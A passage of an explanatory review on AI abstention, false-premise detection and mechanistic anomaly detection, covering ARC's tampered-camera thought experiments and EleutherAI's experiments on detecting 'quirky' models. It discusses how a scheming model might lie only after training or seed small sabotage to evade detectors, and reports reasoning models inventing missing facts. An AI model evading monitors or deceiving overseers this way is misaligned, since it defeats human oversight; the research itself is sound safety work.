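A question can falsely assume that a concept applies. "Why do the beams stay at 281 K?" assumes that the beams have a temperature. But if the still tank never cooled, "Why did the still tank cool to 100 K?" also makes a false assumption, even though the concept of temperature applies to the tank. A CREPE score combines both kinds of case.

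Wagner also built a system that lets a model answer only when both its activations and its confidence pass a threshold. The system had to answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions and let through no more than 50% of wrong answers to answerable ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it met both limits while keeping 12 of the 16 correct answers in the SelfAware test set. A single threshold on confidence also met both limits but kept only 5 of the correct answers.

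As with conformal prediction, these limits hold only for questions exchangeable with those used to check them. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the questions, and it certified both limits for Llama in 68 of them. None of those 68 systems exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions on the test set. But all the questions came from SelfAware, so the repetitions did not test the limits under a distribution shift.

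### Asking the model to report the problem

A model whose activations contain signs of a false assumption may be able to report it. Wagner tested this by asking the models whether they could answer each question correctly, whether the answer they had given was true, and whether the question rested on a false assumption. On CREPE, the best of these reports had an AUROC of 0.67, and all did worse than the probes on the activations. When asked about assumptions, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to questions with false assumptions.

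Telling a model to challenge false assumptions mainly made it challenge more questions. Without the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions in a sample of 120. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false assumptions and 78% of sound questions.

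Wagner then gave Llama the instruction only when a probe on its activations suggested a problem. Llama challenged 42% of false assumptions and 14% of sound questions. If a quarter of all questions rest on false assumptions, as in CREPE, about half of these challenges would be justified, compared with 30% when Llama always receives the instruction. Many of the justified challenges would still give the wrong correction. When Llama always had the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the questions with false assumptions.

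*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) came closer to testing concepts that cannot apply. Lee had Gemma 3 4B classify 85 test statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. One statement described a plane figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model labelled 58 statements paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy at separating coherent from incoherent statements, with both groups weighted equally, was 0.67. A linear probe on its activations reached 0.79.

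Lee's study is small and uses a small model. Lee also wrote every coherent statement as a control for an incoherent one, so the probe may have learned some other difference between the two groups. A reader can see the contradiction in "square circle" from the words alone, whereas the sentence "the gas is at 281 K" contains no contradiction.

A model may also identify a problem with a question when asked to look for one, but ignore it when asked to answer. An example question in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) begins by stating that quenching and tempering, two different metal treatments, are the same. A model asked to judge the question identified the error, but models asked to answer such questions often solve the part they can and ignore the error. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models, which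 write out intermediate steps before answering, have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. It is therefore worth asking a model separately to judge the question.

None of this establishes that models can report their internal states accurately. Wagner and Lee compared the reports with labels people had given the questions. A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when it writes, and even an honest report would leave that information out.

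### Tests of abstention

*Abstention* means declining to give a reading or an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench to test it across 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They count a response as abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty, or identifies what is wrong with the question. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with people on 88% of a sample.

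The benchmark covers six kinds of question. The example below about a dog's medicine comes from the benchmark, and the others adapt its categories to the gas.

| Kind of question | Example | Why a direct answer is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | How warm was a tank that burst before anyone measured it? | Nobody has the information |
| Stale | How warm is the tank today? | The model's information is old |
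| Underspecified context | How much medicine does a dog need at 5 mg per kg? | The dog's weight is missing |
| Underspecified intent | How warm is a room with a hot radiator? | The person hasn't said which part they mean |
| Subjective | Is 281 K pleasant? | The answer depends on the person |
| False premise | What is the temperature of the opposed beams? | The question assumes that they have one |

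*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) assigns thirteen parts of AbstentionBench to underspecified context and three to false premises, so an average over all parts mostly reflects whether models notice missing details. Only the false-premise questions directly test for a concept that doesn't apply, and many of those contain ordinary factual errors instead. Some subjective questions come close, because people may disagree about what a word covers.

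Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. How often the models abstained on unanswerable questions varied by dataset, from nearly always in one dataset of questions with unknown answers to almost never in a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct, checkable answers in training pushes models to commit to an answer. A system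 prompt describing when to abstain helped, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

The damage may depend on what the training rewards. A later paper reports in its title that *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) argues that when a model fails to abstain, it is answering a different question from the one the person asked. This explanation fits the beams well, because "281 K" is the right answer to "What temperature would the nitrogen have if it weren't flowing and its molecules had this much kinetic energy?"

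### Current models

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, using 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question appeared in two forms, one that included the correct answer among the options and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both forms included the option "I abstain from answering".

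When the correct answer was available, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The largest increases were from 63.0% to 74.1% for ChatGPT Astra and from 36.1% to 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and only these two were statistically significant. Using ChatGPT Astra's abstention to detect missing answers would give an AUROC of about 0.56.

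When the correct option is present, the test counts abstaining as a mistake, even if the model doesn't know the answer. Language models wrote and screened the questions, and no Arctic expert checked them. The concepts in the questions apply throughout, so the results reflect knowledge of Arctic research and attention to the options.

A current model does much better on some causal questions. In *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly throughout one group of questions on both of the benchmark's exams. On the more realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 86.7% of the abstention items about whether the data could identify a causal effect, but only 11.1% of those about estimating effects or diagnosing bias. Statisticians have formal rules for deciding whether data can identify an effect, so a model can apply them instead of relying on a feeling of confidence, but there are no comparable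 rules for a concept such as injury.

Researchers can also increase abstention by changing a model's activations. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a direction found from question-answering benchmarks. This raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, but abstention on ordinary conversation also rose, from at most 14% to between 64% and 90%. A Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction seems to control withholding in general, without identifying the questions that call for it.

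### Nonsense questions

Of these tests, Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* comes closest to measuring whether a model notices that a concept doesn't apply. It has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Some apply a real mechanism where it doesn't belong, and others refer to plausible frameworks that don't exist. Three language models grade whether each response clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it.

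In May 2026, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of the 100 premises, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Anthropic's Claude models passed 70% and then 90% from late 2025, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object. Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, suggests that particular training choices led to the improvement. These results are evidence that language models can learn to question a premise.

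The scores don't show how many sound premises the same models would reject. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Qwen2.5-7B came close to objecting to everything when Wagner told it to challenge false assumptions. The three graders also agree only about 80% of the time.

People can also recognise these questions as nonsense. A language model that reads "two opposed beams of nitrogen" can draw on what physicists have written about equilibrium and reply that the beams have no ordinary temperature. If an AI represents a situation in variables that nobody has described in words, it has no such text to draw on, and people may not know which of its answers to question.

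## Can a detector check why the AI gives a reading instead of how the input looks?

If people can't tell from an AI's answers alone which ones to question, they might look at how the AI produced them. Researchers usually explain this with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and an AI predicts what they will show. The owner cares about the diamond, but the AI predicts only pictures. A camera may show the diamond because it is there, or because a thief has fed the camera a false picture.

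If a thief tampers with a camera and an AI still correctly predicts the camera's pictures, the AI presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its activations. Getting such information out of an AI is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The obvious method is to train a probe on cases where the owner knows whether the diamond was there. In all of those cases, the diamond is there whenever someone watching the cameras would think so, so the probe could learn to read what that person would think instead of whether the diamond is there. Jayabahu's probes had the same problem when their training examples came only from conversations with allies.

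Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu wanted a method of *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), which flags outputs that a model produces for different reasons than it does on a trusted set. Jenner (2024) points out in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* that people don't have to understand these reasons, since a detector only has to pick up that they have changed.

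### The normal reason

The method starts with a function f that runs the AI on an input and returns a number for some property of the AI's output, such as whether the predicted pictures show the diamond in place. Over the trusted set, which contains cases where the diamond appears only because it is there, f varies around an average, E[f].

The next step is to find an explanation, π, of why f behaves as it does on the trusted set. The explanation has to refer to the network's weights and inputs. "The AI learned to match reality" doesn't help, because it is equally true during a theft.

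When a new input x* arrives, the detector works out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

π accounts for. If π accounts for too little of it, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose that f = a + b, where one part of the network sets a to 1 if the diamond is in place, and another sets b to 1 if the cameras are receiving false pictures of it. In the trusted set, the diamond is in place 90% of the time and b is always 0, so f averages 0.9, and the explanation for this average is that f equals a. Now a thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras false pictures, so a = 0 and b = 1. Then f is 1, as in most trusted cases, but the explanation implies that it should be 0, so the explanation has failed. A real network won't divide into such clear parts, and nobody will know in advance what each part does.

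In Christiano's version of the theft, the picture normally stays the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but only because the thief studied the diamond and built a lookalike. Even an atom-for-atom copy would break the normal explanation, which is that the atoms stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Swapping the diamond is an enormous disturbance, even if it happens to leave the atoms in the same arrangement.

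### Odd inputs and odd reasons

An OOD detector measures whether an input is unusual, while MAD concerns whether f handles the input in an unusual way. Either can happen without the other. In the comments on the forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano mentions a test for prime numbers that shows the difference. To test a number n, the method picks a whole number x and checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. For example, with n = 5 and x = 2, xⁿ is 32, and both 32 and 2 leave a remainder of 2.

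Every prime passes the test for every x, and so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If the trusted set is the primes below 1,000, then 561 looks much like its members but passes for a different reason. A 300-digit prime passes for the same reason as the trusted primes, although it looks nothing like them. Other programs can quickly tell 561 from a prime. Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient program couldn't tell apart, but he had no general argument that an efficient program can always distinguish such mechanisms.

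The gas has similar cases. Still nitrogen at 900 K set off the familiarity detector although the temperature formula works for it. The tank with six matched beams passed a comparison of the three axes, and it would also pass a pressure check, because the pressure on all six walls matches what the ideal gas law predicts for 281 K. The pressures agree in still nitrogen because collisions have scattered the molecules in every direction, whereas in the tank of beams they agree because someone matched the beams. A detector that could test whether collisions produced the agreement would accept the hot nitrogen and flag the beams, even if nobody had thought of six beams beforehand.

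That works only if the AI keeps track of velocities. If its world model contains only density and mean energy, it produces the reading of 281 K in the usual way, and there is no anomaly to find. Ramana Kumar raised a general form of this problem in the same forum discussion. The AI might have circuits that act like a belief in lasting objects on the training inputs but never quite represented them. On a new input, those circuits could operate as usual and predict that the diamond is undisturbed when it is gone.

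Christiano replied that he couldn't construct such a case and tentatively thought it impossible, provided that the AI's predictions were correct. If the AI predicts the wrong pictures, people can train it on the new data. An AI that used only the density and mean energy of the six beams would make this mistake. It would predict the right wall pressures at first, but if the molecules started without rotation, it would fail to predict that the pressures would then fall as the gas settled towards 168 K. Kumar complained partly that nobody could test the claim, which is fair as long as "explanation" has no exact definition.

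### What counts as an explanation

ARC hopes to explain a large network's behavior with *heuristic arguments*, because nobody expects to prove why the network behaves as it does. These arguments estimate a quantity step by step and may turn out to be wrong. Their main rule is the *presumption of independence*, which is to treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the hope that making this kind of reasoning precise would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

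A small example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, written by Eric Neyman in 2025. Three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each 1 half the time. A circuit computes

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Presuming that the brackets are independent, the circuit outputs 1 with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because x₂ appears in both brackets. Someone can repair the argument by adding the *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

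P(both) = P(first) × P(second) + covariance = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8

Two cameras can replace the brackets in this example. Suppose the diamond is in place in half the trusted cases and each camera shows it exactly when it is there. Both cameras then show a diamond half the time, whereas they would do so only a quarter of the time if they were independent. A heuristic argument explains the difference by tracing both pictures back to the diamond. If a thief sends the same false picture to both cameras, they still agree, but for a different reason, which the detector should pick up.

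Christiano also suggests *causal scrubbing*, a method from another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, as a possible definition of an explanation. A researcher proposes which parts of a network produce some behaviour and what each part responds to. A program then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposal implies that this should make no difference. If the behaviour persists, the proposal passes the test. These replacements are closely related to interchange interventions. To detect anomalies, engineers could look for new inputs on which the replacements do change the output.

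With either definition, the explanation may include bad reasons along with good ones. The trusted set may contain a little tampering that nobody noticed, or the network may assign tampering a small probability. Christiano proposes a pessimistic test, in which engineers choose a number ε that they believe is larger than the share of the behaviour due to bad reasons. The detector then checks every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. If any of those sets fails to explain the new case, the detector raises an alarm.

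Suppose that, among the trusted cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90%, the lock stopped a thief in 9.4%, and a siren scared the thief off in 0.6%. If ε is 1%, a set of reasons must explain at least 99% of these cases to qualify. Every qualifying set includes the lock, so the detector accepts a new case in which the lock holds. It flags a case in which the picture is false, because the three honest reasons already explain all the trusted cases. But it also wrongly flags a case in which the siren scares a thief off, because the other two reasons already explain 99.4%.

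Lowering ε to 0.5% would make the detector accept the siren. But if the 0.6% had been unnoticed tampering, the same change would make it accept the tampering, because it has no labels to distinguish the two. The trusted set must therefore contain very little tampering before ε can safely be set this low. Christiano adds that the sets must consist of whole mechanisms, and that the method fails if individual cases can be selected for them.

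### A new defence can look like a new trick

These false alarms on rare reasons are less serious than another kind that Christiano describes in the same essay. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, but later a thief does try and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond really is in the vault, but it is there because the AI intervened, whereas in the trusted cases it was there because nobody touched it. A detector sensitive enough to pick up tampering may well pick up this difference too, and flag the AI's defence as it would flag a theft.

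David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, pressed this objection in a series of posts that began with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommended the series in a notice titled *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In Matolcsi's example, the trusted cases contain no nanobots. A robber then builds a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI shoots down the swarm with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary could group this case with the usual reasons and still exclude tampering.

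Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that the nanobots would cause a false alarm but expected such alarms only in fairly outlandish situations. He feared that even a robber with a slightly different drill would cause one. He also doubted that they really disagreed, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. An ARC member who replied to him listed false positives in MAD among the objections that "loom largest".

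This is the same problem as in the hot tank example, except that the mechanism is unfamiliar instead of the input. Even when a detector looks inside the AI, novelty doesn't always mean the mapping has failed. But an unfamiliar mechanism may be a better sign of failure than an unfamiliar input, since a new kind of input often triggers a familiar mechanism, as the 300-digit prime does.

A commenter on the forum thought that useful tasks would nearly always fall into the gap. If an AI designs the first cure for some cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with, so the patient can't recover "for the normal reason". Christiano answered that the normal reason matters only for why the patient *appears* healthy on camera, which should be that the patient is healthy. The way the patient became healthy can be entirely new. The difficulty is making a detector check why the patient appears healthy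 while ignoring how the patient became healthy.

### Sensors that disagree

Christiano thinks a detector can't check the reason for a reading with only one sensor, such as a camera, because nothing distinguishes "the diamond is safe" from the other events that lead up to the picture. A second sensor gives the detector more information. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody touches it or because the AI defends it, that one fact makes both the camera and the plate readings look normal. A thief who wants to fake both readings has to tamper with the camera and the plate separately.

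Christiano turns this into a test on partial explanations. A candidate explanation must explain why the two sensors usually agree in the trusted cases and, separately, each sensor's reading in the new case. The detector looks for the candidate that does worst at explaining why the sensors agree in the new case.

After a clever defence, every candidate explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, because each sensor is responding to that fact. It also explains why the sensors agree, so the detector raises no alarm. After tampering, a candidate can include the thief's effects on the camera and the plate but leave out the covariance that comes from one thief having caused both. The sensors' agreement then looks like a coincidence, and the detector raises an alarm. Christiano thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until ARC knew more about how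 explanations would work.

According to Matolcsi, ARC's later version relies on half-finished tampering being detectable. Suppose the AI plans to lock the door and chase the thief. If someone deletes one of those steps, the thief may get away with the diamond, and then both cameras show an empty vault. But if the AI plans to let the diamond go and send a false picture to one camera and then the other, deleting the last step leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing an empty vault.

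The owner could therefore ask the AI to predict the camera pictures for parts of a plan as well as the whole, and reject the plan if any part would make the cameras contradict each other. The nanobot defence would pass, because removing half the AI's nanobots might lose the diamond but wouldn't make the cameras disagree about whether it was there.

Matolcsi likes the idea but has several doubts. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets of steps, though he expects a clever search could avoid trying them all. A more awkward problem is that the check can reject an honest plan when the robber, not the AI, tampers with the cameras. If the AI defends both the diamond and every camera, deleting half its steps leaves some cameras undefended, and the robber's false pictures then contradict the true ones. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

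The test can also miss tampering. If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, the plan has one step, "hire them", and the cameras agree with each other whether or not the AI takes that step. A good fake diamond might go undetected in the same way, because the cameras would all show the fake if it were put in place and an empty vault if it weren't.

For the case of the hired workers, ARC proposed deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the claim that a certain worker will deal with the first camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if someone deleted that fact.

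It is also unclear whether the explanation would contain the right parts. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock shelves. A similar explanation for the vault would be that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. That explanation fits honest protection and tampering equally well, so it can't distinguish them. Yet Matolcsi sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of people and machines pursuing goals.

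### A slow model that settles the right answer

Because it is hard to say what should count as an anomaly, ARC often studies an easier case that it calls *safe distillation*. Engineers have a trusted model T that answers correctly but needs a very long time to reason. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, but worry that U may behave well only until it detects that training is over. An anomaly is now any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would give, so there is no dispute about whether the nanobot case counts.

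If T were fast enough to run on every case, engineers wouldn't need U or a detector. The detector therefore has to run in roughly the time U takes. This may be possible in principle, because U learned to solve the same problems, and whatever it uses to find the right answer may still be in its activations when it gives a wrong one.

Matolcsi doubts that having T makes the search much easier, though it does make the question clear. ARC's rough plan was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. If U is a strong chess network and T is the textbook procedure that works through every possible continuation of the game, the two will often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine which of U's activations would correspond to which parts of that procedure. He is hardly more hopeful about a T that reasons at length in words, searches the internet or consults people.

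A detector that checks reasons might miss a model that deliberately gives false readings. Such a model might tell the truth in training and lie later for the same broad reason, that each serves its long-term goals. Christiano has a good reply. If the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth, and in the trusted cases always concludes that it should, then a partial explanation can replace that decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and explain the trusted cases equally well. That explanation fails as soon as the model decides to lie, so the pessimistic rule raises an alarm. Matolcsi responds that reasons defined this narrowly bring back the false alarms, and that a scheming model may already have committed small acts of sabotage in the trusted cases, which would make a large one less novel.

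### ARC's work since 2025

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which Neyman calls the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that an algorithm can always do at least as well in the same time by working from the network's structure, if it is given a suitable explanation of that structure.

ARC's algorithm must not assume that unseen cases resemble the cases it has seen. Neyman imagines a network that takes n bits, for which a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0. Someone then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Extrapolating from this sample would give an average of 1, but the algorithm should estimate 100/2ⁿ, which includes the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, until it receives an explanation of why the others should also be 1. This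 rule suits mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), where the concern is that good behaviour on the trusted set may not carry over to new inputs.

The approach should help most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about 3 million.

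ARC now has a solid result of this kind for a simple type of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the averages and covariances of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. To improve accuracy, they add cumulants, higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. They run no inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They also prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when the allowed error is small enough.

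The networks in the main experiments have random weights and have learned nothing, so they contain no concept of a diamond and no normal reason for showing one. Trained language models have been harder. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton and his team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers with one to four layers. Their method based on the models' internals beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that treat a model as a black box. ARC has since opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for random networks.

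MAD still has a place in the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Neyman describes training a model against two detectors at once, one that looks for catastrophic outputs and one that flags outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer lists MAD as optional and says it is mostly on hold. He says nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

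Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is more hopeful about the groundwork. In *Returning to ARC*, he bets on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%. He concedes in a footnote that ARC has recently spent little time on using the causes of a regularity to define what a model should aim for, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

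Christiano has also changed his answer to one of Matolcsi's main worries. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if researchers can take such facts as given, they might also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, and so miss deception. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano says ARC now intends to explain everything about the computation itself and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. ARC hasn't yet tested whether the two kinds of fact separate so cleanly in practice.

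Other researchers have looked for unusual activations without a theory of explanation, with mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

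## How well do mechanistic anomaly detectors work in experiments?

To test whether a detector flags outputs produced for unusual reasons, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. They usually train one to handle some inputs normally and others by a different rule, then check whether the detector can tell the two apart. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

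Bob's rules are meant to resemble plausible mistakes. For sums, his rule adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so a model answering as Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers yes if the city is east of Greenwich. That rule gives the right answer for Tokyo, which is both north and east, so the answer alone often doesn't show whether the model used Bob's rule or the correct one.

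Mallen and colleagues trained 96 of these models, one for each pairing of 8 base models with 12 tasks. Their trusted set was the easiest quarter of the questions, asked with Alice's name. They trained a probe on every layer to predict the answer, collected the probes' outputs into a list, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of each new list from the trusted ones. Then they tested the detector on the hardest quarter of the questions, asked with either name. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were nearly perfect on most tasks where a model had learned to treat the two names very differently.

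These results are hard to interpret because every trusted prompt contained "Alice". A detector could do well simply by reacting to "Bob" as an unfamiliar word.

### More names

Johnston and colleagues closed this loophole by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set used only four names of the first kind, and the test used the other twelve plus twelve of the second kind. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so novelty no longer showed which rule the model was following.

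Detection got worse, or at least did not improve, on every task except modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock). EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, had expected the extra names to make little difference to the original detector, since a probe that predicts the answer should not depend on the name. But its AUROC fell significantly, so some of the early success probably came from recognising the names.

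Johnston and colleagues used two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and a wide range of detectors. They measured several things about each model:

- its activations at various layers;
- *attribution*, an estimate of how much the answer would change if someone replaced the activations of one small part of the network with their average;
- how much similar replacements would harm a probe trained to predict the model's answer;
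- the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the output of another network that reshapes activations into a simple statistical distribution;
- the score of a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements;
- how far the answer moved when they repeated the question after suggesting an answer.

They also tried several ways of scoring how unusual a measurement was. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the *local outlier factor*, which is high when points are much sparser around a given point than around its nearest neighbours. For the sparse autoencoder, one score counted the active features that had never been active on a trusted example.

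All of these scores are computed *online*, as each input arrives. An *offline* detector can first process a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test inputs vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. This makes a shift in the activations easier to detect if all the Bob-like prompts share it.

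With this score, the average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The best online detectors averaged 0.852 and 0.762. EleutherAI notes that the offline problem may be easier here because Bob has only one strategy, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If each anomaly were of a different kind, a batch would help much less.

Attribution comes closest to checking the reasons for an answer, because it estimates which parts of the network produced it. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations. On Llama, the best attribution detector averaged 0.730. The misconception probe and the repeated questions did poorly on Mistral, at 0.642 and 0.506.

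The offline detector also worked when the two rules gave the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral, compared with 0.964 when the answers differed. Christiano wanted detectors to have this ability because a model that is right for the wrong reason may be wrong next time. But an alarm therefore doesn't show that the present answer is wrong, and someone who only wanted to know whether Tokyo is in the northern hemisphere would count an alarm on a correct answer as false.

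### Tasks on which detection failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Faulty rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Raise the first digit by one | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Does this city have a large population? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.909 | 0.494 |
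| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Does one sentence imply another or contradict it? | Does the second contain a word such as "not"? | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | Does the accompanying text contain it? | 0.524 | 0.415 |

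On all five arithmetic tasks, at least one detector was nearly perfect for each model. On the other tasks, average detection performance for Llama was close to chance.

In some cases there was little to detect. Llama, for example, never properly learned the faulty rule for the hemispheres task. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their results by task include this one, so Llama's overall average may look slightly worse than it should.

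The science questions had a different problem, because more than 99% of the correct labels were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones. A detector trained only on activations that go with "true" would flag nearly every hard question as anomalous, whichever name it contained. Using the model's internal activations did not remove this common problem with unfamiliar inputs.

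The distance between the two kinds of prompt in the model's activations was the best general predictor of success. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An engineer can't calculate the ratio in advance, because it requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

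Separation inside the model is only loosely related to how differently the model behaves. Llama learned the faulty rules for populations and reviews, but the best detector scored only 0.581 on populations and 0.741 on reviews. In modular addition, Mistral's behaviour hardly changed with the name, yet detection was excellent. In a later update, EleutherAI calls the results "discouraging" for its methods. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the difficult tasks but still "unambiguously quirky", so a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these detectors don't reliably flag.

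Llama is the more capable of the two models, which raises the worry that detection gets harder as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found the opposite.

### Combining detectors

Engineers can catch many more anomalies by using two detectors that miss different ones. If each detector misses 20% of anomalies and their misses are independent, only 4% would get past both. The second detector adds nothing if it misses the same anomalies as the first.

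Johnston and colleagues measured how closely the AUROCs of different detectors correlate across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. These detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, so adding one to another won't make detection work on a task where the first is at chance. The researchers suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

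That conclusion is slightly stronger than the numbers support. A correlation between average scores shows that two detectors tend to do worse on the same tasks, but on a task where both score 0.8, they could still miss different prompts. Settling this would require comparing their errors prompt by prompt.

Attribution seemed better to combine with activations, since its correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.60, and it sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did not. But simple combinations didn't help. In earlier experiments on Mistral, EleutherAI got an average AUROC of 0.871 from the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone, 0.850 after joining the two kinds of measurement, and 0.843 after averaging the two scores. Giving a weaker signal the same weight as a stronger one can worsen the result, so a more selective combination might still work.

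### Tampering with measurements

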